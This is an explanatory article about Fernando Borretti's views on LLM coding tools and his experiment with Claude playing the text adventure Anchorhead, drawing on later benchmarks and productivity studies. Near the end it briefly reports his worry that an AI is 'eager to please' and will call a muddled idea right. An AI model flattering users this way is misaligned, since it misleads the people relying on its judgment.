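# Fernando Borretti on using language models for programming and their effect on software work

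## Fernando Borretti's programming work and his posts about AI models

Fernando Borretti is a software engineer who designed the programming language Austral and writes a personal blog, mostly about programming languages, databases and developer tools. Since 2023 he has also written about AI models. Those posts cover image generators, AI-written prose, the future of office work and a text game played by a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude. In a January 2024 essay, he directly addressed tools that use an LLM to write code. Since then, he has mentioned programming with LLMs only in posts about other subjects.

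### Austral, Rust and flashcards

Borretti announced Austral on 28 December 2022. It is a systems language, designed for software that manages memory and other machine resources directly. In *Introducing Austral*, Borretti offered "Rust: The Good Parts" as one way to think of it, comparing it to a better-known language. Austral's main feature is linear types. The compiler requires a program to use some values, such as an open file or a block of memory, exactly once. Code that frees the same memory twice, or opens a file and never closes it, does not compile. The algorithm that checks this takes 600 lines of code, according to Borretti's *How Austral's Linear Type Checker Works*, and many of those lines are comments and error messages.

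Borretti wanted his programming language, Austral, to be simple enough to fit in one person's head. In LambdaClass' *Interview with Fernando Borretti about Austral*, published on 24 December 2023, he explained why he left out type inference (the compiler working out for itself what kind of value a variable holds) and macros (code that rewrites other code before it runs). He said that type inference saves the writer microseconds but adds minutes for later readers, and that macros make the code that runs different from the code on the page. He prefers programs that generate ordinary source code, because people can read the result, debug it and keep it under version control. He was talking about compilers, so these remarks don't state a position on AI-written code.

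Borretti worked in Rust for two years on the backend of a business product. He had previously studied the language as research for Austral, he writes in *Two Years of Rust*. He therefore knew its hardest part, the rules on which code may use a piece of memory, in great detail, but had never written a Rust program much longer than 60 lines. He came away liking the language. In his experience, Rust code that compiles almost always works, and the remaining bugs usually came from misunderstanding the specification. On his consulting page, he offers Rust, SQL and compiler work, along with what he calls formalization, which means turning vague product ideas into concrete software.

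Borretti wrote his flashcard program, hashcards, because two existing apps, Anki and Mochi, irritated him. *Hashcards* describes a card collection as a folder of text files, which the user can edit with any editor and track with the version-control tool Git. The program identifies each card by a hash, a short code computed from the card's text, and schedules reviews with a published algorithm called FSRS. Borretti considers typing in cards the bottleneck in studying, so he marked the words to hide with square brackets, which need no shift key on a US keyboard. The program is publicly available as a Rust package (docs.rs, *hashcards 0.4.0*).

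### Models, tokens, context, harnesses and agents

An LLM is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue text. Given a prompt, it writes a reply, which can be prose or code. It reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and companies that sell access to models charge for both input and output tokens.

The context is everything the model receives for one reply, including the instructions, the conversation so far, and any files the user has added. Its maximum length is called the context window. The model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies, so the software has to send the relevant history again each time, which makes long sessions expensive. In 2024, Borretti compared language models to a tireless polymath with amnesia who forgets everything after about ten minutes.

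The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It controls what goes into the context, what gets stored for later, and which tools the model can use, such as ones for searching a folder or running a program.

A coding agent is an LLM in a harness built for programming. It works over many steps, reading and editing files, running commands and trying again. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines coding agents mainly by this loop, in which the LLM writes code and tools then compile, run or test it. Code autocomplete, which is simpler, suggests the next few lines while a person types, and the person accepts or ignores them.

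### The posts on AI in date order

Borretti's own index supplies the first two dates below.

- 22 February 2023: *And Yet It Understands*, with the subtitle "In high-dimensional vector spaces, numerical optimization is omnipotent."
- 5 January 2024: Borretti, in *Thoughts on LLM Agents*, asked why software that strings LLM calls together kept failing at complex tasks.
- 2025: Borretti, in *Coarse is Better*, compared old and new image generators and found the new ones much better at making images and far worse at making art.
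- January 2026: Borretti, in *Letting Claude Play Text Adventures*, described an experiment in which Claude, the LLM made by Anthropic, played a long text game under different harnesses.
- 18 May 2026: Borretti (2026), in *Human Bottlenecks*, argued that AI changes little for most people, because they have no serious use for it or because the limits lie in themselves.
- June 2026: Borretti, in *Human Routers of Machine Words*, attacked people who publish AI-written prose, including the README files that introduce software projects.
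- June 2026: in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti took up the fear that AI will do all white-collar work and end social mobility, and argued against the hope of escaping through savings or a job at an AI lab.

### Copilot and agents in January 2024

When LambdaClass asked Borretti in an interview how Austral would work with other languages, he said he was not too worried about C++, since in the future an LLM would port the entire C++ codebase "no problem". This early remark about LLMs and code was an aside, perhaps half a joke, and he gave no date. Something close to it has since happened with C. In November 2026 Willison quoted Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, on agents that had converted 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust. But "no problem" looks less accurate. Stenberg wrote that during those three weeks or so, the real project fixed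 a little over 200 bugs, and none of the rewrites had those fixes.

*Thoughts on LLM Agents*, published twelve days after the interview, is about what the tools could do at the time. Borretti already used GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, and was happy with it. He wrote that it improved his programming productivity "by like 40%". He did not say how he got the number, and the wording suggests an estimate based on how fast he felt he was working, so it is weak evidence of the actual gain. He also called Copilot "just a faster horse", meaning that he wrote the same code sooner. He wanted an agent that would write the code for him and free him for more worthwhile work.

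His test for such an agent was whether a programmer could point it at a repository, describe a change in general terms, and come back an hour later to a pull request (a finished change ready for review). No agent could do this. He named AutoGPT, babyagi and gpt-engineer, and said he had yet to hear of any of them doing anything impressive. He described the failures one sees in agents' transcripts, but did not report trying a named agent on a specific task himself.

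He spends most of the essay looking for the reason. He thought part of it was who was building agents. People with the money to train a model would change the model itself, while a programmer who only had paid access to someone else's model could only build software around it. So the people best qualified to make agents work were working on the models instead.

He also blamed the agents' design. Agent builders saw that ChatGPT could reply with a poem, a program or an explanation, and they designed equally general systems with a long-term memory, a short-term memory and a central executive. In his view, those systems never worked, while Copilot, which is narrow, did. Copilot uses a large layer of ordinary software to turn the current file and repository into a prompt for one job. He suggested that LLMs may do best at small tasks that a person can supervise, such as writing a single function.

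A thousand lamps running at 90°C will never heat an object to 100°C. Likewise, stringing together more calls to the same model may never produce enough complexity for sustained work. A second analogy comes from Stephen Wolfram's classes of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by simple rules. Some grids settle into a uniform state, some repeat, some turn chaotic, and a few produce complex structures that last. Failing agents reminded Borretti of the grids that never produce lasting structure. They kept returning to the same goals, or produced aimless monologues. Or they split a task into subtasks, one of which was to do the work itself, then split that subtask again, without end. These analogies illustrate the failure more than they explain it, although the first suggests that a more capable model might help.

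He ended without a conclusion, only a list of possibilities that fit the evidence:

1. Some undiscovered principle rules LLM agents out.
2. The models are not good enough yet, and the next generation will work.
3. General designs are doomed, and developers should use LLMs in narrow places inside larger programs.
4. The designs are too simple, and working ones will look messier, more like biology.
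5. The trouble lies at the boundary between the model and ordinary software, and developers need to train the whole agent as one system.

### Later remarks on his own use

In his account of hashcards, Borretti wrote that he had spent a lot of time arguing with Claude about the best format for the cards. The account was online by 14 December 2025, when someone submitted it to the forum Hacker News. His first format put each card on one line, with a slash between question and answer. That made cards of several lines awkward, and he settled on lines that begin with Q, A or C. He did not say which version of Claude he used, which ideas came from it, or whether it wrote any of the program.

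In January 2026 Borretti had Claude write small games for an experiment in Inform 6, a language for text adventures. Claude first wrote an escape-the-room game of under 100 lines, then a larger heist game with several rooms, which Borretti found unsurprising. The experiment used the Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 as players, but he did not specify which model had written the games. The games ran, and Claude could win the smaller one in under ten turns. He dropped them because they were too stylized, linear and uninteresting, a complaint about their design rather than their code. Nobody had to maintain the games afterwards, so they are weak evidence about using Claude to write larger software.

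Borretti has also worked on an AI agent that reads code to look for vulnerabilities in web applications. The security company Harmony Intelligence built the agent, and the company's chief of staff, Elysha Png, describes his work in an undated testimonial on his consulting page. According to Png, he made benchmarks from real vulnerability research and reviewed the agent's findings on real audits to weed out false positives. Png also reports that the company has delivered no false positives to customers, though the agent's error rate before review could be quite different. The testimonial is the client's view of the work, and Borretti gives no opinion of the agent there.

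Several of Borretti's posts do not mention AI, even though a reader might expect them to. *Two Years of Rust*, which people were discussing by June 2025, has sections on tooling, refactoring and hiring but does not mention AI assistants. Borretti (2025) wrote about programmers' emotional reasons for choosing their tools in *You Can Choose Tools That Make You Happy*, and about build and deployment files in *Some Data Should Be Code*, without discussing AI in either. The topics listed for Func Prog Podcast's *#6 Fernando Borretti* (2025), a two-hour conversation, are Austral, linear types, Rust and OCaml. These omissions are not evidence that he had stopped using Copilot or that he avoided the newer tools.

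### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Borretti's posts show a change in his assessment of coding agents and similar tools. In January 2024 he wrote that agents "don't really work". In May 2026 he wrote that they became useful only when the models crossed a certain threshold of capability, and that nobody can put GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, into a harness and get the results of GPT-5. This explanation is closest to the possibility, one of five he gave in 2024, that the models were at fault, though he does not refer back to the earlier essay.

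He does not say when the threshold fell, or name a project that changed his mind about agents. Willison puts an inflection point for coding agents in November 2025, with the models Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Borretti was using Opus 4.5 two months later, so the newer models may have persuaded him, but this is a guess. His standards may also not have changed. In 2024 he asked for an agent that could deliver a finished change, and the tools may simply have improved enough to do that.

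Borretti opens the 2024 essay by calling LLMs the most important invention since the Internet, so he did not start out as a sceptic. He complains about agents in it, but as someone who wanted them to succeed. His interest in harnesses also continued. In 2024 he noticed that agent builders had reinvented cognitive architectures, which are fixed designs for the parts of a mind such as memory and goals, often without knowing the field existed. Two years later he called agents like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "accidental" cognitive architectures, and wondered whether one deliberately based on the theory would perform better.

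## His experiment with Claude as a game-playing agent

In January 2026, at a hackathon organized by two of his friends, Borretti set out to test whether a harness (the software around a model) based on a cognitive architecture would beat a plain one. The hackathon's theme was mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model's network. He hardly knew PyTorch, the usual library for such work, so he worked on the harness instead.

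### Cognitive architectures and the choice of a game

Borretti wrote that research on cognitive architectures had "never yielded anything useful", but he thought its designs might make up for some weaknesses of LLMs. Soar, one of the oldest of these architectures, dates from the early 1980s. It keeps the current situation in a working memory and applies if-then rules to choose the next step. If the rules don't settle the choice, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve it. Separate long-term memories hold general facts and records of past events. ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human thinking, also keeps facts apart from rules.

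He sketched a version of Soar for an LLM, then needed a task that could show whether it beat a baseline. He rejected math problems because a model could answer them in one go, a chatbot because it needed a person at the other end, and a coding agent because it was too freeform and too dependent on tools. His results are therefore evidence about how Claude handles a long task, not about how well it programs.

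He chose *Anchorhead*, a text adventure by Michael S. Gentry. In a text adventure, the player reads descriptions of places and types commands such as "go southeast". These games have long-term goals, puzzles and a map to explore, all in text. *Anchorhead* is a horror story in the style of H. P. Lovecraft that takes hundreds of turns and covers several in-game days. The player can ignore the plot and wander around most of the town from the start, so an agent has many chances to get sidetracked.

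### Full history against notes

A program called dfrotz runs the game in a bare command line, and Borretti wrote a short Python script to connect it to Claude. With his first harness, which he called trivial, each turn went as follows:

1. The script added the game's latest text to a stored history.
2. It sent Claude the instructions and the whole history, including Claude's own earlier comments.
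3. Claude wrote a reply of at most 512 tokens, with its command on a line of its own and any reasoning around it.
4. The script typed the command into the game and added the full reply to the history.

Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, mostly wandered around the map. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 easily solved the first puzzle, breaking into a real estate office and finding the keys to a mansion. Borretti had expected the growing history to confuse Claude about the map and its goals until it went in circles. Instead, he was limited by running out of credits.

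He designed the second harness to be cheaper. It sent Claude only the last five turns and a list of notes, which Claude could add or remove by calling a tool. Claude could no longer see anything from earlier turns unless it had saved it in a note.

| | Full history | Last five turns and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the office | About 10 turns | About 40 turns of fumbling with garbage cans, after a long detour |
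| Finding the house | About 100 turns | Never |
| Reaching the second day | About 150 turns, or about 200 | Never |
| Input tokens per request | Over 40,000 near turn 350 | 10,000 at turn 500 |

With notes, Claude toured the town and wrote a great deal down before returning to the office, and took about 250 turns to get the keys. It then walked in circles for hundreds of turns, adding notes that repeated earlier ones, and reached the turn limit without finding the house. Borretti gives two different figures for how long Claude took to reach the second day with the full history. He does not explain the difference, but the figures may come from different runs.

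### What the tokens cost

With the full history, Claude rereads the whole game on every turn. Borretti's chart shows requests growing in a straight line. If they start near zero and reach 40,000 tokens at turn 350, each turn adds about 114 tokens. The first request is then 114 tokens long, the second 228, and so on, which makes the total

114 × (1 + 2 + … + 350) = 114 × 61,425 ≈ 7 million input tokens.

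The total grows with the square of the number of turns, so a game twice as long would take about 28 million tokens. The text of the whole game, including Claude's replies, comes to only 40,000 tokens, and nearly all the rest is repetition. In *zork-bench*, Aiken (2026) found similar straight-line growth from turn to turn when he had models play Zork, a text adventure from the 1970s, though with large spikes where a model did a lot of reasoning. One run with Claude Sonnet cost him $50.

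Notes reduced the number of tokens in each request, but they may not have reduced the number needed to make the same progress in the game. If those requests also grew linearly, to 10,000 tokens at turn 500, each turn added about 20 tokens and the whole run used about 2.5 million. On the same assumption, Claude with the full history used 1.3 million tokens to reach the second day if it took 150 turns, or 2.3 million if it took 200. With notes, it used more than either figure and never reached the house.

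Prompt caching can lower the cost of sending the full history with every request. The provider stores the part of a prompt it has already processed and charges less when the same text is sent again. Each request in a full-history run begins with the exact text of the previous one, so nearly all of it can come from the cache. A similar Claude harness on Ecosyste.ms keeps the cache working by only adding to the conversation. Over Borretti's 350 turns, about 40,000 tokens would be new and the other 7 million or so would be cached. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal rate, he would pay for the equivalent of about 740,000 ordinary tokens. The code in his post does not turn caching on. A five-turn window would benefit less from caching because the oldest turn drops out each time, so the text no longer matches.

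Using a cheaper model also makes more turns affordable. In Entropic Thoughts' *Updated LLM Benchmark (Gemini 3 Flash)*, a blogger gave each model about $0.15 per attempt at nine text adventures. He wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does well without a spending limit, but on that budget it used up the money before it could accomplish much, and cheaper models such as GPT-5 Mini got further.

### The well in the garden

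Borretti couldn't tell quickly enough whether a run of *Anchorhead* was making progress, so he turned to the two small games that Claude had written for him in Inform 6. Claude could win the larger one, the heist, when it was given the full history. He then tried a harness that gave Claude the last five turns and a scratchpad it could read and rewrite.

Borretti had expected Claude to trim and edit the scratchpad, but it only added notes and never deleted any. It also got stuck in a garden that was a red herring, where it kept trying to tie a rope to a well and climb down. It could see only the last five turns, so it could not tell how long it had been trying. It noticed only when its most recent 20 or so notes were all about the well. Then it left the garden and solved the final puzzle, but hit the turn limit two turns short of winning. A tidier scratchpad might have hidden the pattern for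 longer.

Earlier models had the same trouble. In Entropic Thoughts' *Getting an LLM to Play Text Adventures*, the blogger gave models a scratchpad and the result of their last command, but they tended to save the wrong things. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose character had to undress for a shower, kept moving between the sink, the toilet and the shower, looking for a safe place to put a gold watch. Finding one gradually became its main goal. The blogger then had the model keep a log of its last 20 actions and answer set questions about its goals and unsolved puzzles, and many of the short loops stopped. The same questions might have helped Claude in *Anchorhead*. With them, though, the earlier models still failed at harder games, and showing those models more of the transcript did not seem to help.

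### Gaps in the comparison

Borretti does not say how many times he ran each harness, or which model produced the turn counts. Agents vary from one run to the next, and one lucky guess near the start of *Anchorhead* could save dozens of turns. The second harness also both removed most of the history and added notes. A run with five turns of history and no notes would have shown whether the notes helped.

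He never tested the Soar-style design, so the poor result with notes is weak evidence about cognitive architectures either way. He compared a plain harness with one nearly as plain, and ended with a list of pieces he still wanted to try. One was to split the notes into separate memories, such as a to-do list and a record of places, which he considers close to Soar. Another was a map, which the harness could build from the game's text or Claude could build with a tool for linking rooms. A third was to have Claude summarize each finished run, with a short walkthrough to the last point where things were going well, so that the next run could start from there, though this felt to him like cheating.

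Claude may also have known parts of *Anchorhead* already, since transcripts of the game are online and Anthropic may have trained on them. *GLM 5.2 playing text adventures* avoids Zork for this reason and uses newer games. But a model that has seen the solution can still score badly. Aiken describes a model that typed "echo", the right answer, as soon as it entered Zork's loud room, yet most models found fewer than half the rooms in 500 turns. Training data can't easily explain the gap between Borretti's two harnesses, since Claude played in both, but it could make the quick break-in at the office look more impressive than it was.

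### Later results

One poster in *Letting an LLM play interactive fiction*, a thread on a forum for text-adventure fans, saw Borretti's experiment as a choice between paying "through the nose" for tokens and watching the AI go in circles. That was a fair description of the two harnesses, and models of that period did not do much better in other tests.

Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes a test by Long Phan and colleagues on 25 classic Infocom games. Models received the full history for up to 500 steps, which caching made affordable. As the history grew, sometimes past 100,000 tokens, models often made mistakes about what they had done, such as treating an item they had never picked up as already in hand. In *Wishbringer*, most struggled to get back down a cliff, though they only had to reverse the directions they had used to climb it. Borretti had expected this kind of confusion,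 but his runs may have been too short to show it. In *TextQuests* (2025), the full paper, Claude Opus 4 made 26.4% progress without hints and 60.5% with the games' official hints. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in solving the puzzles, which better memory alone would not fix. *TALES* (2025), a study with another collection of text adventures, found no agent that could finish the whole set.

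Better evidence about the harness comes from tests that keep the model fixed and change its memory. In *AgentOdyssey* (2026), GPT-5 played long text games and then answered questions about the game world. It got 71% right with the full history, 62% with summaries and 32% with no memory, though summaries also cut the token count by about 29%. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script* (2026) tested models that run the story while someone else plays. Adding a layered working memory to GPT-4o-mini cut its contradictions of the planned plot from 26 to 4. But replies that conflicted with the player's latest input rose from 13 to 38, probably because the memory had compressed concrete actions into vague summaries.

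Borretti wanted to try maps, but the evidence that they help is mixed. Aiken had models play Zork with no tools, with a map they drew themselves, and with a complete map from the start. The models explored about equally well when they drew their own map. Their results varied widely with the complete map, and Aiken suspects that loading it used up too many tokens.

By the summer of 2026 newer models were doing better. In April Derek James built his own ten-room dungeon so that no model could have seen a solution. The player has to find three keys to unlock the exit. In the hardest puzzle, a crank in one room turns another room, whose openings must line up with its neighbours' doorways. James reported in June, in *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, that all the models he had tried, up to Claude Opus 4.8, had failed. They failed even though his harness supplied a map and a detailed memory,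 and made the agent write down hypotheses and choose actions to test them. Agents sometimes got through the rotating room, but by luck.

In July, James described progress in *Testing Fable 5 on Text Adventure Games*. Sonnet 4.6 had worked out what the crank did but failed to record it in the harness's diagram of causes. After James modified the harness to suit Fable 5, that model recorded it correctly in a single trial.

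In August James announced the first complete solution in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*. Opus 5 took 76 turns, against 48 for perfect play. It solved the rotating room partly by accident. It guessed that the crank opened a lock in another room and went to check. The lock was unchanged, but on the way back it noticed that a passage had opened, and it corrected its diagram. Later it wasted seven turns on wrong ideas about a magnifying glass before finding the right one. James checked afterwards that no hints had leaked to the agent.

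The model probably explains most of this success. The June harness already had the map, the memory and the enforced hypotheses, and the older models failed with it. This fits Borretti's later view that agents became useful only once models were capable enough. But James made "a couple of tweaks" to the harness the night before Opus 5 won, and he does not say what they were. He reports no run of Opus 4.8 with the final harness and none of Opus 5 with a plain one, so the harness's contribution is unknown. The evidence is also limited to one finished game.

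Differences between harnesses can also distort the scores. In the comments on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a reader pointed out that Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses in one turn than earlier models could. Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to finish the game, but its lower step count partly reflects the longer queues.

Other tests suggest that models have improved greatly since Borretti's experiment. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzle games, GPT-6.2 scored 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model released a month earlier, scored 2.8%. Harnesses also affect performance, including in programming. An engineer at Anthropic used prompts and harness design to raise Claude's performance well above its baseline at web design and at building whole applications, but both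 efforts eventually reached a limit.

A test by Epoch AI, a research group, was discouraging for Borretti's idea of carrying lessons from one run to the next. The group had models play a long card game 10 or 30 times and encouraged them to take notes and learn from their mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve with practice. Epoch AI has since reported that frontier models, starting with GPT-6 Astra, score above the median human on average, but they may play better from the first game without learning anything from their notes.

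## What he thinks a programmer must still supply

In *Human Bottlenecks*, from May 2026, Borretti lists what people hope to get from AI, including an executive assistant, a tutor, a keeper of notes, a writer of flashcards, and ten times the productivity. He argues that people keep coming back to these ideas because the ideas never seem to work out. He thinks this is because most people have no serious use for such a tool, and because most people are held back by internal problems that a tool can do little about. He does not discuss programmers in particular, so applying either reason to them is an inference.

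### A serious context of use

Borretti takes the phrase "serious context of use", meaning a real need that the tool serves, from Andy Matuschak, who researches software for learning and thinking. People often tell Borretti they want an app in which AI writes their flashcards, and he doubts that many of them have ever written a flashcard. He says people who do use flashcards would gain little from such an app. He gives no argument for this, and it fits poorly with his account of hashcards, where he called typing in cards the bottleneck in studying. He may think that writing a card is part of learning its content, but he does not say so.

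He makes the same case about AI tutors. He predicts that someone with the ghost of the mathematician John von Neumann in their laptop would read one chapter on some topic and forget about it, which would probably be rational, since their job does not require the topic. Two school trials from 2026 partly support him. Oreopoulos and Low found in *One Click Away* that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used the AI tutor they had. In Google DeepMind's trial in Sierra Leone, teachers led the sessions and the tutor helped, with maths scores rising by 0.26 standard deviations in eight weeks. The teachers may have supplied the reason to learn that Borretti finds missing, though the trials differed in too many ways to be sure.

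Borretti proposes testing the idea of an AI executive assistant by asking what exact actions an AI looking over your shoulder could have taken during one day at work that would have made a difference. He suspects the assistant would mostly tell people to do things they already know they have to do.

Most working programmers could answer more easily. An agent could have traced a broken build to the change that caused it, or edited the five files needed to add a form field for a customer. Borretti liked Copilot in 2024 for much the same reason, since it let him more quickly write code he was going to write anyway. But agents can't yet do a programmer's whole day of work. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

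The test also requires that the action would have made a difference, which is harder to show. In a survey of 349 technical workers by the research group METR (2026), the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on how METR worded the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard that once would have taken far longer but isn't very important to the project. A programmer with a real job can therefore still end up doing work that serves no real need, because it now takes little time.

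Seven respondents put the gain in value at ten times or more on at least two of the questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### Limits inside the person

For his second reason, Borretti draws an analogy to Liebig's law of the minimum, an agricultural rule that a plant's growth is limited by its scarcest nutrient, so adding more of the others does nothing. He thinks people are usually limited by executive function (the ability to plan, start and finish tasks), intelligence and knowledge.

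He draws on his own ADHD when discussing executive function. To-do lists, calendars and timers only took him from zero to "kind of functional", while stimulant medication treated the cause. He doubts an agent could match the medication. A reader with attention problems replied that they started more projects with AI but finished no more than before. A coding agent differs from a to-do list because it does some of the work itself. If an agent writes the tests for old code, a programmer who keeps putting them off may not need more willpower, though someone still has to start the agent and read the result.

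Borretti doubts that software around a person could add 30 points to their effective IQ, just as no harness (the software around a model) will get GPT-5's results out of GPT-2. But a person working with GPT-5 can use a model that may have more knowledge than they do, while a harness around GPT-2 contains nothing smarter than GPT-2. Borretti partly anticipates this objection by asking what use the human is if the AI does all the thinking, though someone who only wanted a working program might not care.

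Knowledge matters most for programming. Without it, Borretti argues, people don't understand a question, why it matters or how to judge the answer, and they never think to ask it. He is not saying that they need knowledge to write good prompts. His example is Claude Shannon, who remembered Boolean algebra, then an obscure branch of logic, and saw that hardware could carry it out. A search engine would not have helped someone who had no reason to search for it. Similarly, a programmer who has never heard of race conditions, bugs that appear only when two operations overlap in time, will not ask an agent to look for them. A good agent may check for them anyway, so this part of the argument could weaken as models improve.

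The evidence on knowledge is mixed. O'Reilly reports that Harvard Business School researchers studied 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their expertise. AI helped all of them about equally with brainstorming, but those furthest from the field did 13% worse than the experts at carrying out the work. Cui and colleagues ran three field experiments with 4,867 software developers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained more, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). The assistants were older and simpler than today's agents. Even the less experienced were professional developers, so they probably knew enough to reject a bad suggestion.

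### Testing whether the person is the limit

If the person always limited the work, a better model would change little. A pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes close to testing this. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

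The model was therefore an important limit on that task. But METR had chosen the problem, and running time is easy to measure, so participants did not have to work out what was worth doing or how to recognize success. Those are the things Borretti thinks people need knowledge for.

The pilot has no group working without AI, and METR has struggled to run that comparison. Its 2025 trial found that AI tools, now far out of date, made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task.

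| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Newly recruited | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore probably missed the work where AI helps most. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger but can't say by how much, and developers' own estimates are a poor substitute. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed studies of coding assistants and found that positive effects were more common in developers' perceptions than in objective measures. The same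 caution applies to Borretti's 40% figure for Copilot.

### More code than finished software

In ordinary work, a better model may matter less than it did in METR's pilot. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026, and many developers went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard used the interruption as a natural experiment and found that the amount of work developers merged into their projects barely changed, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article. The study is observational and covers less than three weeks of lost access, so it only weakly suggests that something other than the model limited how much work developers merged.

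Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a likely cause. Using records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, they compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. The number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for changes. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would have followed similar trends without the tools, which nobody can check directly.

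MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar narrowing among individual developers, whose coding activity rose by as much as 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The developers also released more in popular app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. Some of those apps may have had no serious context of use.

These studies support Borretti's title better than his argument. The bottleneck they found is human, but it is colleagues' time for reading code, which a firm can address by hiring more reviewers or having models do part of the review. Borretti was writing about limits inside a person's own brain, which he thinks AI can't affect without far more advanced biotechnology. A product manager who replied to the essay described another bottleneck. In their experience, conflicting requirements and changes of mind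 had often held projects up, while programming hardly ever had.

### Writing as thinking

A reviewer of generated code may be the first person to think it through. Borretti made the same complaint about prose in *Human Routers of Machine Words* (June 2026). He argues that people who publish AI-written text leave the thinking to the reader, who has to check every "because" and "therefore". He calls these people crude names, including "waste of biomass", and at least two readers said they stopped reading there.

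Borretti rejects the defence that the ideas are the author's and only the writing is the AI's. He argues that nobody can inspect an idea until its author expresses it, so a claim to have good ideas behind bad text is unfalsifiable. He also doubts that finished ideas exist in the head at all. He expects that a scanner able to read thoughts would find a contradictory mess of memory, feeling and intuition. Explaining these thoughts to someone else forces the author to be precise, which is how the author discovers that an idea is incomplete or contradicts itself. People learn from these failures which ideas to drop and how to improve the rest. Someone who leaves the writing to an AI misses those lessons and, in his view, has not done the thinking.

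Borretti says he has been through this many times when writing software. Anyone can imagine a programming language as fast as C and as dynamic as Lisp. C is fast largely because its compiler works out most things, such as whether a variable holds a whole number, before the program runs. In Lisp, a variable can hold a number now and a list later, and a programmer can replace a function while the program is running, so the computer has to keep checking what it is dealing with. People notice that the two goals conflict only when they work out the details. The designer then has to make choices that permanently rule out many other designs.

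In the Hacker News discussion of Borretti's essay, one reader answered that just-in-time compilers had solved this problem. Such a compiler works while the program runs. If it detects that a variable has so far held only whole numbers, it produces fast code for that case, and falls back to slower code if another kind of value appears. The reader called this "a caching problem", since most things in a program could change but rarely do. That is a good answer, though these compilers use extra memory, slow start-up and take a great deal of engineering. It also suggests that working through a design in prose can make a goal look more contradictory than it is, and that somebody may have to build the system to find out whether the contradiction is real.

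### From prose to code

In his essay, Borretti names blog posts and README files but never condemns generated code. In 2024 he wanted an agent that would write his code for him, and in January 2026 he had Claude write the small games for his experiment. He comes closest to objecting in the Hacker News thread, where his concern is for the people who have to read generated pull requests. A user called zetalyrae, who replies as the essay's author, complains there that some software projects have closed to outside contributions because maintainers are tired of reading "AI-written slop pull requests".

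One could still infer that the argument extends to code. If programmers discover that a plan doesn't work by writing the program, an agent that writes it for them takes away that chance. The inference is stronger for a new design than for the tenth form in a business application, where the plan is already settled.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested part of this extension. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about their code, then added features to it with only the chatbot to help.

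Students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. The two groups did about equally well at adding features. The agent's users started with better code but understood it less, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Those who approved the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those who let changes through automatically, but this was still below the chatbot group's average. There were only seven of these file-by-file reviewers, and they knew somewhat more to begin with.

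The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now old, but a stronger model would not obviously make people read its code more closely. More importantly, the students received a finished specification, so the study shows that people who write code understand it better, but not that they are more likely to notice a bad plan.

Some of Borretti's readers thought he had underestimated how much people think while they use AI. One described talking with an LLM for at least 30 minutes before having it write a first draft. Another called the work that goes into prompts a thinking process in itself. Borretti himself spent a lot of time arguing with Claude about the format of his flashcards. Such conversations require a person to put vague ideas into writing. This fits loosely with Balepur and colleagues' finding that students who turned the requirements into code terms for the agent understood their code better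 than those who pasted the requirements in. Borretti's best reply is that the AI is "eager to please" and will call a muddled idea right. He offers no evidence of how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason to ask the model for objections.
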